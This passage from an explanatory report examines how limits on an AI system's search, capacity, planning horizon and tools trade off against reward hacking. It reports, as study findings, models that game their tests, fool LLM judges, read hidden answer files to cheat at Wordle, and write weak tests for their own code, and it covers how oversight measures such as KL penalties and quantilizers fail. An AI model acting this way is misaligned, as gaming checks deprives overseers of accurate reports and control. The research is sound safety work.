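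High ranks can cause a different problem. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), increasing the rank of a common type of adapter sometimes made the policy collapse and stop working. With large batches of data, this happened at rank 64 in both runs. The adapters used only a small fraction of the directions available to them, and the number they used didn't predict which policies would collapse. Training the whole model used even fewer directions. An adapter's declared capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much of it training uses.

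Exploits can also be easier to learn than the intended task, which is a more basic problem for the capacity account. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with another language model as judge. The model learned to fool the judge faster when it trained on only 20 percent of the problems. The paper concludes that fooling the judge generalizes more easily than solving problems correctly, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes on every question, while the mathematical skills needed vary by question. A limit on capacity could then remove honest solutions before it removes exploits.

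Making a particular exploit harder to reach has clearer benefits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play the word game Wordle with the answer hidden in the computer's files. Each model made 30 attempts at each of six levels of difficulty, which ranged from a file in plain sight to an encrypted one buried among many folders. Hacking fell steadily as the answer became harder to find. Two models cheated every time when the file was in plain sight and never at any higher level. This supports ordering plans by what they can reach, as a list of permissions does, but that ordering requires the designer to know where the exploit is.

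A penalty on distance from the original model can block useful changes as well as harmful ones. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding problems without a penalty hacked its tests in up to 49.8 percent of responses. A strong KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within three points of its level before training, so the training achieved little.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

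The direct test has to go past the turning point to find it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) derives a rule for stopping earlier, which works if the designer can set an upper bound on the proxy's error.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Its expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. After removing any differences that can't affect how the rewards rank policies, we can treat the proxy and the true reward as directions in the space of frequencies. The proxy's error is the angle between them. Suppose the designer knows that this angle is at most θ.

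Training moves the policy through this space. At first it can move straight in the proxy's direction, but it eventually reaches the edge of what is possible, for instance because no action can have a probability below zero. It then has to move along the edge, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. Its angle to the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ, so the true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. That is the same as cos φ < sin θ, which gives the rule. Stop when

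increase in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × (the rate when moving straight in the proxy's direction)

Training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest possible rate if θ is 30 degrees, or less than about 17 percent of that rate if θ is 10 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. With the rule and the correct angle θ, it never did. But because the rule guards against every true reward within that angle, it often stopped training too soon and lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Setting θ too high makes training stop earlier than it needs to, while setting it too low can be as bad as having no rule. The falls were also less severe in short-sighted agents, which supports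 limiting the planning horizon.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know such a limit for a general-purpose AI system, because people can't express everything they want as a mathematical function. They therefore can't know how the gap between what they want and the proxy is distributed, or where further optimization starts to do harm. The paper warns that continuing to optimize anyway could lead to an irreversible loss of control. It proposes either stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

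The argument doesn't show that people can't measure what they can't write down. The company has no formula for a resolved complaint, but its customers can report whether theirs was resolved. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of this kind. Developers can also learn from earlier systems. *SimHack* (2026) uses the course of reference training runs to predict when detectable reward hacking will begin in a new run. Its predictions remained useful when the researchers changed the model's size, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate. Strong optimization also doesn't always cause harm. Four of Pan's nine proxies caused none, though the systems involved were much simpler than the ones Maier and colleagues have in mind.

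Their argument is much stronger for kinds of exploit that nobody has seen. Pan and colleagues found sudden drops that smaller networks gave little warning of, so a developer who extrapolated from those networks would have missed them. They also tried to detect bad policies without measuring true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tried did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

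The same uncertainty weakens the proposed remedy. A developer who can't locate the breaking point can't tell whether a safety margin is wide enough or a smaller model is small enough. They can widen the search in small steps and test each one, but only where people can notice and undo the harm from going a step too far.

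## What the restriction costs

A company that limits its system's search can lose in three ways. A better plan may lie outside the class that the system searches, which is called approximation error. The penalty may be larger than the real error, so the system passes over a better plan that it found. Someone also has to judge plans by their true value, which takes time and money.

### Which costs shrink with more data

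In the earlier example with three classes and 200 labelled cases, structural risk minimization (SRM) chose an option with a measured error of 0.15, although the largest class contained one with 0.12. If the options were plans for handling complaints and the measured errors equalled the true ones, the caution built into SRM added three percentage points of error. With more than about 440 cases, SRM would choose from the largest class, and the extra error would disappear.

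Excess caution shrinks with more data because the penalty shrinks, though any part of the penalty that the designer added to allow for systematic error stays the same. The approximation error of a given class doesn't depend on data. SRM reduces it only by moving to a larger class, so a permanent limit, such as a ban on spending money, keeps its approximation error however much data the company collects.

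The cost of judging grows with the number of cases. Going from 200 cases to 440 takes 240 more judgements. If each judgement requires a $5 phone call and each badly handled complaint costs the company $10, the extra calls cost $1,200 and save 30 cents per complaint. The savings cover the cost of the calls after 4,000 complaints.

Some judgements are far more expensive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Grading took experts days, so the researchers could study only two papers. With two judged cases and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for a single plan chosen beforehand, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. If each judgement cost $2,000, the 240 extra judgements would cost $480,000.

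### When the proxy is exact

Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy equals each plan's true value exactly. The best of 16 candidates is then worth 1.77 on average, and the best of 1,000 is worth 3.24. Capping the search at 16 candidates instead of 1,000 therefore loses 45 percent of the value without preventing any errors, since the proxy has none.

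A wider search has an advantage under any continuous distribution, not only the normal. If someone draws 16 candidates and then another 1,000, each of the 1,016 is equally likely to be the best, so the larger set contains the best one 98.4 percent of the time. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) express this advantage in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. The best of n candidates rates 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points above the best of m, which is 718 points here.

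An exact proxy has no sampling error, so the correct SRM penalty is zero and the system should search as widely as its compute allows. Under SRM, the cap on search therefore varies by task.

Mathematical proof comes closest to this case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), his work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. A cap on the number of attempts would only have made the proof harder to find, because a wrong attempt fails the check and wastes only effort and computing time.

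A proof checker is an exact proxy only if it works correctly and the theorem is the intended one. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reports that two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the standard definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library and found that they matched. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, and Mint reports that two of them have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The mathematicians also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. These precautions matter more as search widens, because a wider search is more likely to find an exploitable flaw in the checker.

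Even an exact check covers only the finished proof. An agent could still misuse its computer while searching for one, so limiting its tools can make sense even when limiting the number of candidates would be pointless.

Most work has no such check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its evidence includes the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

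Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a cap at half that amount would not have limited them. The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made, so a bad proxy wasn't the main problem either. The agents mostly responded to the objections by adding caveats to their findings. Newer models may use a large budget better.

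### Google DeepMind's objection

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, considers limits on how strongly an agent optimizes. Examples are quantilizers and agents that accept the first plan above some threshold. The idea is that finding a way to cheat takes more optimization than finding the intended behavior. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect a significant loss of performance because such limits restrict planning and execution uniformly. They therefore don't expect the benefit to justify the loss.

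A defender of SRM can reply that a capacity penalty is zero when the proxy is exact, is small for plans in the early classes, and falls as people label more cases. A fixed cap of 16 candidates would restrict the search for a proof as much as the search for a reply to an angry customer, but a correctly set penalty would restrict only the search for the reply.

This reply fails when the proxy has a systematic error of unknown size. Two tasks with the same classes and the same number of labelled cases get the same penalty, even if only one of them contains exploits.

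Limiting the search can reduce the value of the plans a system chooses, as the earlier best-of-N example with a noisy proxy shows. Without exploits, the expected true value was 2.29 with 1,000 candidates. With one exploit in 1,000 plans, the best cap was about 16 candidates, and the expected true value was 0.91. Suppose half of a system's tasks have exploits at this rate and half have none. A designer who can tell the two kinds apart can set a separate cap for each and get an average of 1.60. A designer who can't must use one cap for both, and the best choice, about 28 candidates, gives an average of 1.13, almost 30 percent less. Finding even this cap requires knowing how common and how harmful the exploits are.

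Trial and error is a poor way to find the cap. Demski and Scott Garrabrant warn in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that loosening a quantilizer will seem to improve performance until the quantilizer fails, possibly suddenly. A designer who judges each step by the proxy score would have no reason to stop loosening it before it fails.

Shah and colleagues assess limits on the planning horizon separately and more favorably. In what they call myopic training, developers don't reward an agent for results beyond a short time limit. For example, an agent that writes tests for a program and then the program itself could learn to write weak tests that its code will pass. If the developers train the two steps separately, the agent gains nothing from writing weak tests.

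A simple version of this restriction might produce agents that can't plan ahead, which would make them useless for many purposes. An overseer could remedy this by rewarding each step according to how sensible it looks. The overseer wouldn't give weak tests a high reward, because they don't look useful, even if it never noticed how the agent could exploit them. Most of the limits in this part of the paper remain untested on frontier systems, but researchers have shown that combining the restriction with this kind of oversight can prevent multi-step cheating. The agent can still make long plans if the overseer approves of them, so it is less restricted than a planner that simply ignores the distant future.

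The paper is also fairly positive about giving agents narrow tasks and limited resources. It argues that this would lose little value, since inventing a cure for a disease, for example, takes deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. The objection that restrictions lose value therefore applies mainly to limits on how hard a system searches, and less to limits on what it may use.

Many tasks also don't need the highest possible score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that receives an acceptable range of results, such as ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. Many plans usually meet such a goal, so the planner can choose among them by how cautious they are. The planner needs a model of the environment, and the range must cover what people care about. If it covered only customer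 ratings, a false promise of a refund could easily meet it.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that maximizes the helpfulness of a language model's replies but only requires their harmlessness score to pass a threshold. In one test, with GPT-4 as the judge, its win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 percent higher than that of a method that maximizes a weighted sum of several scores. Accepting an adequate score on one measure can thus leave room to improve another.

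### Choosing policies from logged data

SRM does nearly as well as a learner who knew the right class in advance, and the official in Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's study of treatment rules could get a similar guarantee. But that official had data from an experiment in which everyone had some chance of receiving each treatment, while a company is more likely to have logs of what its staff chose to do.

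Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization*, study this situation. The learner has n records, each showing a situation, the action someone took and the reward that followed. It doesn't know what the other actions would have earned. It has several classes of linear models for predicting rewards, and each class leads to a policy. For a class whose models have d parameters, the shortfall compared with another policy π is, ignoring constants and logarithms, at most

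approximation error + √(d/n) × coverage

The coverage term is large if π takes actions unlike those in the logs. Ideally, the learner would do nearly as well as the class with the smallest total, but Lee and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this, even when the classes are nested. For any factor, however large, there are nested classes and a number of records for which every method has a case where its expected shortfall exceeds the smallest total by that factor.

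Suppose staff offered a replacement 10,000 times and a refund ten times. A small class of models might be built on the assumption that customers react to both offers in closely related ways, so that the data on replacements reveals a lot about refunds. A larger class would treat the two reactions separately. The small class predicts the effect of refunds well if the assumption is right, but its predictions could be far off if it's wrong. Ten refunds are too few to tell whether it's right, and another 10,000 replacements wouldn't help.

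The theorem concerns particular sequences of classes, so it doesn't rule out good choices from logged data in general. Lee and colleagues also show that a learner can balance any two of the three sources of error:

- If every class contains an accurate model, the learner can lower each action's predicted reward according to how poorly the logs cover it, then take the action with the highest result in any class.
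- If the learner accepts a guarantee that depends on the worst-case coverage, it can set aside some of the records and choose the class that predicts their rewards best. In a simulation, this nearly matched the best class once there was enough data.
- If complexity doesn't matter, the learner can simply use larger and larger classes until one fits.

The company could also collect the missing data by offering refunds to some customers at random. That adds to the cost of judging plans, and it's acceptable only for actions that are safe to try.

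### How much performance restricted agents lose

Recent tests have measured how much various limits reduce agents' performance, most often limits on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. A cap reduces performance most on longer tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing security tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours.

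Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so the performance lost to a fixed cap will probably grow. The gains seem to be largest where agents can check their own work. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind many of these results, also compared agents that were told whether each answer was correct with agents that weren't. This feedback helped most on a set of difficult academic questions and a set of programming tasks, where it could guide further attempts.

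A cap can also cost very little, depending on the model and the task:

- In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), agents achieved the vast majority of their successes with fewer than 2.5 million tokens, on tasks that they could solve at all.
- *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports that a larger reasoning budget raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's scores stayed within 3.7 points of each other.
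- In the hacking tests in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models gained little after about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800.
- *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) compares three agents that search the web. Two of them got worse when they were allowed a large number of tool calls.

Capping each session and starting again can improve an agent's result, even when the total amount of search stays the same. Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems with automatic scoring. At first, extra tokens often improved an agent's solution faster than independent attempts would have, but later they improved it more slowly. On a problem about packing shapes, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session.

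These figures reflect more than search breadth, because the system also uses tokens to carry out the work. Most of the tasks also have reliable automatic checks, so a correctly set capacity penalty would hardly restrict the search on them.

Restrictions on tools seem to reduce performance less. *SkillGuard* (2026) tests a system that blocks every action an agent doesn't have explicit permission for. The success rate on harmless tasks fell from 87.1 to 80.6 percent, a difference of eight runs out of 124, which could be partly due to chance. For two of the agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the success rate did not fall.

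The restriction does little harm partly because agents often use more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) finds this common among mainstream agents, especially after a weaker tool has temporarily failed. Training agents to prefer the weaker tool greatly reduced the problem and preserved their general abilities.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, each with a predefined set of permissions sufficient to complete it. On 500 new tasks, the share that the model completed safely rose from 64 to 98 percent. Some of this improvement probably came from practice on similar tasks rather than from learning to stay within permissions. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can perform very well under limits that fit each task. Setting such limits also takes work,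 because someone has to determine what each task requires.

### Who pays for the limit

A developer who limits a system's search loses performance immediately, while the harm this prevents may be rare and may fall on other people. Suppose the limit costs the developer $1 per task in lost sales. Without it, one task in a million causes $5 million of harm, an average of $5 per task, so the limit is worthwhile overall. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the limit saves the developer just 50 cents per task, which is less than the lost sales. The developer would have to bear at least a fifth of the harm to recover the limit's cost.

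Experience may not correct this, because a developer that handles 50,000 tasks a year without the limit has a 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster in any given year. Its system will look as safe as a competitor's limited one and perform better. Shah and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could cause a "race to the bottom" on safety and call for shared standards to prevent it.

Buyers have a reason to accept a limit that reduces performance when they would otherwise suffer the harm themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a broad set of fields still relies on simple models, largely for safety. Organizations in those fields evidently accept weaker performance in return for more predictable behavior. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar trade, in which explicit limits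 on an agent's tool calls, spending or exposure to risk make it more predictable but reduce its autonomy and performance somewhat. But a buyer who compares products by benchmark score sees only the lost performance, because the score doesn't measure the harm a limit prevents.

Insurance could turn the cost of a rare disaster into a regular expense. If the developer in the example were liable for all the harm, a fair premium would be about $5 per task without the search limit and close to nothing with it, if the limit worked. However, insurers would have few past disasters to estimate the risk from, and they would need to verify how widely the system searches. They could price the risk more easily under a hard limit, such as a maximum payout of $20 per customer, because it caps the size of a claim.

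Regulators have the strongest reason to act when the harm falls on people who are not buyers and cannot sue. A rule that applies to every developer also ensures that none loses customers by adopting a limit first. But a single cap for all tasks would be as wasteful as the cap of 16 is when the proxy is exact. A better rule would let developers search freely where a reliable check exists, and elsewhere require them to test the chosen plans against true judgements at the search breadth they intend to use. Regulators would also need access to developers' logs to check how widely their systems actually search.
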